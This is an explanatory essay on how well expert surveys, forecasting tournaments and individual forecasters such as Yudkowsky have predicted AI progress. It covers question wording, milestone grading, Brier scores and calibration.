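The headline result is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. It differs from the middle respondent's answer, although people usually call it the median. In the 2016 survey, the average curve reached 50% after 45 years, while the middle respondent among those who named a year for a 50% chance said 40 years. The gap is partly because the average also includes people who answered a differently worded question.

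The choice of average matters because researchers disagree so much. Suppose five of them give a 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 95% chance of advanced AI by some year. The mean is 42% and the median is 20%. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reports that using the median instead of the mean changes the combined forecast a lot, but he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. He is much more confident that anyone presenting the results should show the whole range of answers. The range is so wide that, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*, somebody roughly agrees with almost any combination of date and probability.

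### How the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability. It gave others a year and asked for the probability. If people had settled opinions, both versions would produce the same forecast. In 2016, the median answer to the first version was a 50% chance within 40 years, but respondents to the second version gave a median chance of 30% for the same period.

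The same thing happened with narrower questions. Respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song said within ten years, but those asked for the probability of this within ten years said 27.5%. In a sample of ten such questions, asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the forecast more. AI Impacts asked another group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the combined forecast was 2061 for all tasks and 2138 for all occupations. In the fourth survey the dates were 2042 and 2098.

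These dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do the surgeon's job too. Full automation of occupations should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, not 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the way they asked may explain part of it. Only the occupations question follows a series of questions about particular jobs, which may make respondents think harder about what could go wrong.

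Adamczewski suggests combining the answers to both questions and is moderately confident that this is better than keeping them apart. It would at least stop readers from choosing the date they like. But it wouldn't show what the respondents believe, and many may have had no firm belief before they opened the survey. An official who saw only the answers to the first question would prepare for the 2040s, while the answers to the second would suggest leaving the matter to a later generation.

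### Grading the 2016 milestones

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, but AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023 with the help of other judges. He reports that six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six later. His own table gives a slightly different count if one includes every milestone that had happened or was overdue:

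| Compared with the median forecast | Number | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 6 | Making a new video of a scene from a different angle; transcribing speech; writing simple Python programs; answering open-ended factual questions; answering questions with no settled answer; explaining moves in a computer game |
| In the same year | 2 | Writing a high-school history essay; winning at poker |
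| Later, but achieved | 3 | Grouping unfamiliar objects; sorting long lists; answering simple factual questions |
| Overdue in 2023 | 5 | Telephone banking; StarCraft; Angry Birds; Atari games after 20 minutes' practice; folding laundry |

The three milestones in the third row were at most about a year late. Alexander found only one outcome outside the experts' 90% confidence range. They had been very confident that AI would beat people at Angry Birds, and it hadn't. He finds the accuracy astonishing, especially for the essay, which the experts in 2016 had predicted for exactly the right year.

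This is the best evidence for the surveys, but it is weaker than it looks. The forecasts for each milestone imply a probability that it would be achieved by early 2023. On a similar grading that counts ten milestones as achieved, these probabilities have a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from giving every milestone a 50% chance. But giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that were achieved, would also have scored 0.21.

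Nobody knew in 2016 what share of the milestones would be achieved, and the experts deserve credit for coming close, since their forecasts imply a total of about nine. They were worse at predicting which ones, though they had some idea, because shuffling their forecasts at random among the milestones would worsen the expected score to about 0.27. AI mostly progressed faster than they expected at writing and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics.

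The grades are also open to dispute. AI Impacts asked when a milestone would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to, but graders can see only what laboratories have done. The Angry Birds milestone may have gone unmet because no leading laboratory seriously attempted it, in which case the forecast that looks like the experts' most embarrassing mistake may not have been wrong.

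Other disputes are about wording. The Python question described a system that receives only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. OpenAI's Codex could write the program by 2021, but it had learned from a huge amount of public code that included sorting programs, so it is unclear whether this counts. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of human players but did not reliably beat the very best, as the question required. Graders also disagreed about whether ChatGPT's history essays deserved high marks in early 2023. A careful grader could defend a total from about seven to fifteen.

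Alexander's grades stop in 2023. The median dates for another twelve milestones have since arrived, nine of them in 2026, so a new grading could change the result considerably. At least one of the long-range forecasts was far too late. In 2016, researchers' median forecast for when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, was 2051. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90.

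### Predicting things that had already happened

AI Impacts asked about the same milestones in the same words in 2022, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander counts nine milestones that arrived earlier than the 2022 median forecasts and none that arrived on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

The absence of late milestones is uninformative. None could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024. His second table also lists two milestones as unachieved that his first lists as achieved; by the first table's grades, eleven came early. The eight surprises are harder to excuse. If the experts' 10% limits had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived before them, even over the whole period up to those limits.

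AI had already reached some of these milestones before the 2022 survey. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. They expected AI to group unfamiliar objects and write simple Python programs in 2025, although Alexander's judges dated both to 2021. AI Impacts had kept these questions to compare survey rounds. Respondents may reasonably have assumed that nobody would ask them to predict something that had already happened, and so interpreted the questions as asking for something harder.

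That explanation doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. The judges decided that it reached five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. The experts still expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, and the order they expected across the milestones barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which AI succeeded.

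Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a waiting time that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, without thinking much about the actual date. If they always answer six years for a problem that seems "hard but not hopeless", they will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. When the milestone arrives in 2023, the first prediction is off by one year and the second by five, though both groups reasoned in the same way.

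The data partly support this suspicion. Forecast dates would have been six years later in 2022 than in 2016 if people had kept to the same waiting times, and unchanged if they had kept to the same dates. The median change was three years. But a few forecasts became much earlier. The date for the Putnam competition moved from 2051 to 2027, which turned out to be about right. So the experts of 2022 had noticed some of the progress in AI, even if they missed much of it in language models.

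### The date moves closer

The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence have also changed, as have those for the automation of all occupations:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The all-tasks and 2024 figures come from Portfolio, and the occupations figures for 2022 and 2023 from DailyAI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2060 for all tasks in 2022, a difference that comes down to rounding.)

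Between 2016 and 2022, the all-tasks and all-occupations forecasts moved in opposite directions. Over the next 14 months or so, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the all-tasks date moved 12 years earlier and the all-occupations date 48 years earlier. AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two conferences to six conferences and journals in that time, so some of the change could come from asking different people. The five-year drop between 2023 and 2024 is smaller but easier to interpret, because AI Impacts used the same six sources both times.

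All three changes in the all-tasks date were in the same direction. A forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year should give it now, so a long run of such changes would suggest that researchers were reacting too slowly to the evidence. Three changes are too few to establish this, and the respondents were mostly different each time, but the errors in the 2022 milestones also look like slow reactions. The December 2024 answers were almost two years old when AI Impacts published them, and were given two months before Anthropic released the model with the one-hour time horizon.

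The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers more recently, in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, which puts the median forecast between about 2028 and 2031. Although the poll is recent, its usefulness is limited by its small sample and its definition of AGI. The definition required only that a system do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. More than a fifth of the respondents thought AGI had already arrived and most of the rest did not, so a survey may not be able to settle even whether AGI exists.

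Researchers' forecasts have moved in roughly the same way as those calculated from computing power. Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2052 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022. The surveyed researchers' forecast moved from 2059 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. These forecasts are about different things, and Cotra and the researchers were watching the same language models improve, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, an official who relied on the survey instead of Cotra's model in 2022 would have been working with a similar date, and probably a later one.

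### What publishing a paper qualifies someone to say

A change of wording can move researchers' answers by decades. Alexander's explanation is that someone can publish at NeurIPS on recognising tumours in X-rays without ever having thought about when machines will be able to do every job. Most respondents are not trained forecasters, and writing machine learning papers gives them no practice at predicting when advances will come. They also get little chance to learn from the survey itself, because only about 45 of the 740 people who answered in 2022 had taken part in 2016. By contrast, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answers repeated questions, many of which will be settled soon enough to score.

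The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. If 10% of those invited reply and 60% of them hold some opinion, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, but narrowing the range requires other evidence about who replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Portfolio mentions a problem that could have the opposite effect. People at the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from, so the survey probably includes too few of them. They have seen the newest systems, though they also have a financial interest in believing that those systems will succeed.

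A larger sample would not have helped much in 2022, because nearly everyone seems to have underestimated how soon language models would become useful.

A survey is much better evidence of what researchers think than of what will happen. AI Impacts' data show that some serious researchers expect human-level AI this century, and that not all of them expect it this decade. The data also show which way opinion is moving, if the questions and the people invited stay the same. Forecasts for particular tasks a few years ahead have some value too. In 2023 the respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. AI coding agents can arguably do both already, so those forecasts were off by a few years at most.

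## Forecasting tournaments and simple extrapolation

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities that events will happen by a set date, and the organisers score them afterwards. People who answer a survey, by contrast, lose nothing if they turn out to be wrong. The organisers can also apply a mechanical rule to the tournament questions, such as continuing the recent trend, to test whether human judgement does better. Several tournaments since 2019 have included questions about AI, and many of the deadlines have now passed.

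### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and half experts. (This tournament supplied the superforecasters' inputs for Cotra's model.) Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded people for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

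By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred. The domain experts here are people who work on AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
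| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students, with six very hard problems over two days. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of the six, which was enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had a bet on the same achievement.

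These probabilities look terrible, but judging how bad they are takes some care. A calibrated forecaster should find progress surprisingly fast about as often as surprisingly slow, so the probabilities she gave to progress at least as great as what occurred should average about 50%. The olympiad result shouldn't count towards this average, because the question would still be open if AI had failed in 2025.

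On the three benchmarks, the superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.366 and the experts' to 0.899. If the questions were independent, the chance that a calibrated forecaster's total *s* would be that low is

$$P = \frac{s^3}{6} \qquad (s \le 1)$$

which is 0.8% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. But the same language models raised all three scores, so the questions were far from independent. If they amounted to a single question, the chances would be about 12% and 30%. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI, while the experts may just have been unlucky.

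The experts' better result on AI doesn't make them better forecasters in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was about 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

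Across all questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

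### People against a rule

The institute also scored two rules that require no subject knowledge. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other continues the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

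The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This favours the rules. Suppose that 20 events each have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives each event a 5% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, better than the 0.05 of a rule that always predicts 0%. But there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, and then the rule gets a perfect score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0025. A rule that ignores dangers can therefore easily win a short tournament, even though it would be a poor guide to the risk of nuclear war.

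The success of the trend rule is more embarrassing for participants, who sometimes knew the trend and rejected it. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with the ranges that Epoch AI used. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training run to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the tournament's experts expected about 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Over six years, growth of 11% a year would not quite double spending, while Epoch AI's rates would multiply it by 6 to 49. Superforecasters also expected algorithms to become at most 1.6 times as efficient each year, about half the rate that Croxton later reported.

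One team argued that the growth in spending could not continue for many more years. Every exponential trend ends eventually, but a forecaster who predicts the end every year will be wrong until it happens, because the argument doesn't show when the trend will end.

The tournament's 38 questions covered many subjects, so the trend rule may have done well mainly on those unrelated to AI. Like Wise's audit, the tournament compared people by their credentials rather than by how they reasoned, so its results don't measure how well first-principles forecasts did.

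### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views on the distant future deserve more trust. It divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with any of these estimates, so people who expected disaster were about as accurate about the near future as people who didn't.

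This could mean that skill at short-run forecasting has nothing to do with views on long-run risk. It could also mean that 38 questions measure skill too poorly to reveal a link. If a fraction *R* of the differences in people's scores reflects skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation *r* will appear as

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R}$$

For example, if *R* is 10%, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as about 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The participants' scores were close together, so *R* may well have been low. Either way, an official can't yet use tournament scores to choose between optimists and pessimists about AI risk.

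More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so if it happens, both groups will have been badly wrong.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter to predict how AI would change during 2025. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while AI Impacts' respondents, who answered at about the same time and used the same definition, put it at 2042.

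The table gives the survey's median forecasts. About a third of the forecasters answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, so some of them started from lower values than those in the second column.

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
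| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

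The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Among the benchmarks, it was furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read the explanations that some forecasters gave and suggests that the Cybench forecast was off because some had not extrapolated the earlier scores and some thought companies would avoid publishing evidence that their models were good at hacking.

No single extrapolation rule would have done best on every question. Extrapolation would have left the revenue forecast too low. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anybody, yet their revenue forecasts were too low by nearly half. On public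 concern, however, predicting no change would have easily beaten their forecasts.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up, so these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Forecasters had doubted that a model could give much help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

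People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder forecasts about benchmarks than people with later dates, who were very slightly more accurate, by a margin that could be chance. Because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, the group's accuracy doesn't show that the world is on track for its median date of 2030, although the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that it would naively suggest this.

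The two camps disagree partly about what benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project whose median forecast for AGI was about 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Someone like Erdil can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of whether machines can do everybody's job.

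### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that asks the same people new questions every month. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. Their forecasts hardly differ by profession, which counts against the common belief that economists are more sceptical than company staff.

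Because the panel keeps the same members, a change in its median can't come just from asking different people, as it could in AI Impacts' surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that keeping the same members may also help identify which experts respond best to new evidence. So far, most experts have changed their forecasts little. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters again answered a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

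*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the spread in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to believe would therefore remove only about half of the uncertainty.

The panel's best-known forecast dates from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a date of 2047.

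The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance lowers the probability by 2050 to about 40% and moves the date for a 50% chance to the late 2050s. AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date for a harder target that includes physical tasks, but the two projects asked different people and combined the answers differently.

### Forecasts that the panel has already missed

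Few of the panel's questions have come due, and the institute does not seem to have published an accuracy report. But some forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

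One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Earlier models had solved three in total, though none had solved more than one. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and companies test many models. The forecast was for the best recorded score, so it was still too low, but the jump in ability may be smaller than it seems.

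The panel also did poorly on mathematics. In its first waves, only 23% of the experts predicted that AI would reach the top of FrontierMath's scale by the end of 2030. In September 2026, the news site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the test's hardest tier and that Epoch AI had declared this tier saturated.

The experts also forecast METR's time horizons, this time at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The old trend of one doubling every seven months gives almost the same answer:

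$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/7} \approx 3.4 \text{ hours}$$

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight by early 2027, so this question will be a good test of whether the experts were right to expect a slowdown.

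These forecasts all missed by being too slow, but that is the only error a forecast for 2030 can show so far. The same limit applies to AI Impacts' 2022 milestones. The benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament are better evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, because they had fixed dates and the forecasts could have been too high or too low.

### What the panel was asked

In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as the chance of that scenario happening.

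The pseudonymous blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that this is a different quantity. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid, would answer 23%, although her probability of rapid progress is zero. An expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel will say so, and that otherwise nobody will, would also answer 23%. The expected share of votes equals the probability of rapid progress only when the panel is sure to be unanimous.

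A critic had also objected that a scenario can be the "best matching" one without coming true. If AI falls well short of curing cancer but is nearer to the rapid description than to the moderate one, a panelist should still choose "rapid". The institute accepted both points and changed its report. The forecasts can still be scored in 2030, but the score will measure how well the experts predicted one another's opinions.

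Small details can also decide whether an event counts. In the survey wave of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released them, so the order didn't count, and forecasters who correctly expected governments to step in have not yet received credit.

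Many of the panel's later forecasts will never be scored, because they depend on a scenario. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress by 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the latest wave, from June and July 2026. The median expert in that wave expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. At most one of these two life expectancy forecasts can be tested, and not until 2100.

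### Forecasting the forecasters

The panel also predicted when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's comparison of AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In early 2026, the median superforecaster expected this to happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to reading this as confidence in AI. Many superforecasters expected AI to win early because of the test's design. Many of the questions are on weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps most, and a new batch of AI systems enters every two weeks, so one may eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but these objections are reasonable.

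By July 2026, the institute thought that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters still did better than the ten best AI systems that summer, but the margin was too small to be evidence of a real difference.

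AI has matched the best humans but not yet overtaken them, so the panel's question is still open. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says that people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027. At present, their forecast looks better than the experts' forecast of 2030 and slightly better than the superforecasters' forecast of 2028.

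### Metaculus and Carlini

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one, ran an earlier AI tournament with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had come due by June 2023. The combined forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall.

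Metaculus forecast these questions poorly, averaging a score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all questions of the same type on the site. On the scoring system Prieto used, higher is better, and a forecaster who treats every outcome in the permitted range as equally likely gets zero. Prieto warns that some of the questions had little to do with AI, such as a set tracking the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The revenue figures for 2025 don't fit another idea he considers, that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind.

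The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that a forecasting exercise can reveal overconfidence before any outcome is known. In late 2024 he asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each one they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. For one question, they estimated what share of the human entrants in a programming contest the best AI would beat. Carlini (2025) points out in *AI forecasting retrospective* that these ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer can fall inside more than half of them, even though a range of 0 to 100% was allowed and certain to be right. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a fad.

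### How much the scores can support

A tournament fixes the question and the probability in advance, so nobody can later claim that a forecaster meant something else, as people still do for Simon and Dreyfus. But a tournament's questions overlap, because one strong language model can raise the scores on several benchmarks as well as its developer's revenue. If the errors on the 2022 tournament's 38 questions had a correlation of 0.2, then by the formula for correlated forecasts they would be worth only about 4.5 independent questions. Most of the questions scored so far also looked ahead three years or less, so they provide little evidence of how well people can predict the 2040s.

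The benchmark scores themselves can be faulty. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, where the AI Digest forecasters had come within a point of the official result. Epoch AI had also doubted that bad questions kept the 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified near 80%, but in February 2026 an OpenAI audit found that at least 82 of its 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every other problem honestly would score at most about 84%, so the faulty tests may have put the forecasters' 88% out of reach.

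Even a sound benchmark would measure only the tasks in it. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning problems, each with a clear goal and quick feedback, and the 2025 result covers five of them. Real AI research involves enormous programs, many jobs at once and goals that researchers must choose themselves. Epoch AI notes that a high score on RE-Bench doesn't imply that AI can automate that work. A forecaster could therefore predict the score perfectly and still be wrong by decades about when AI will automate AI research.

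## The records of individual forecasters

Tournaments score groups of people who answer the same questions. But most people hear about AI from a few prominent individuals, whose forecasts are scattered among essays, bets and social media posts and seldom come with probabilities. Anyone who wants to score such a person must first decide which sentences count as forecasts. An admirer and a critic will choose differently, so the score depends partly on who does the grading.

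### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably the best-known person who forecasts AI from theory, and by 2022 he thought AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not simply adopt Yudkowsky's estimate, because he had a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Two of the examples are clear failures. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless somebody built a superintelligence first. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute was designing a programming language for this, Flare, and promised that it would solve problems that no other language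 realistically could. Garfinkel knows of no important later work that builds on these efforts.

Another example is a claim about how AI would be built. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement who have some deep insights and build an AI without much computing power. Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computation and data.

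Garfinkel called his own list cherry-picked and expected Yudkowsky's record to look better in a full review. He later explained that he had used the examples that came to mind first. He had wanted to claim that a prediction of this kind had guided every stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it. Nobody can calculate a hit rate from such a list, but it counts against the claim Garfinkel kept hearing that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good.

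Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with clean records have mostly never made a big claim. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give his ideas a lot of weight. Suppose that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the ideas behind some project and other researchers are 10% sure. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives it 30% of the weight gets

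$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.1 \approx 0.21$$

which is only about twice the 10% she would get by ignoring him. Ngo thinks that a factor of two rarely changes whether a project deserves money.

Another commenter answered that the differences can be far larger. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them. An official dividing a budget between the two dangers needs the probability, and here I think Garfinkel has the better argument. As he points out, people can be early to an idea because they are more confident than the evidence allows. So even if being first makes someone's arguments worth reading, it gives little reason to adopt their probabilities.

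### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's clearest scored forecast is about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which he and Paul Christiano discussed in late 2021. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%. Christiano conceded after the July 2025 results.

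Christiano had proposed in advance how much the outcome should count. If observers trust two forecasters equally, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \qquad \text{or, had AI failed,} \qquad \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 1.1$$

Yudkowsky therefore gained a factor of two, or one "bit", and had risked losing only about an eighth of a bit. Taken literally, this would shift a 50–50 split of trust between him and Christiano to 67–33 in his favour. Christiano agreed with readers that this shift would be too large, because he and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for a few hours at most.

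Yudkowsky did better than Christiano and the experts in the 2022 tournament, whose median forecast was 8.6%, but he too thought gold was unlikely. His Brier score on the question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. People inside the field could be further off. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, recalled in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) that in 2021 he had expected AI to score 30% on the much easier MATH benchmark by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

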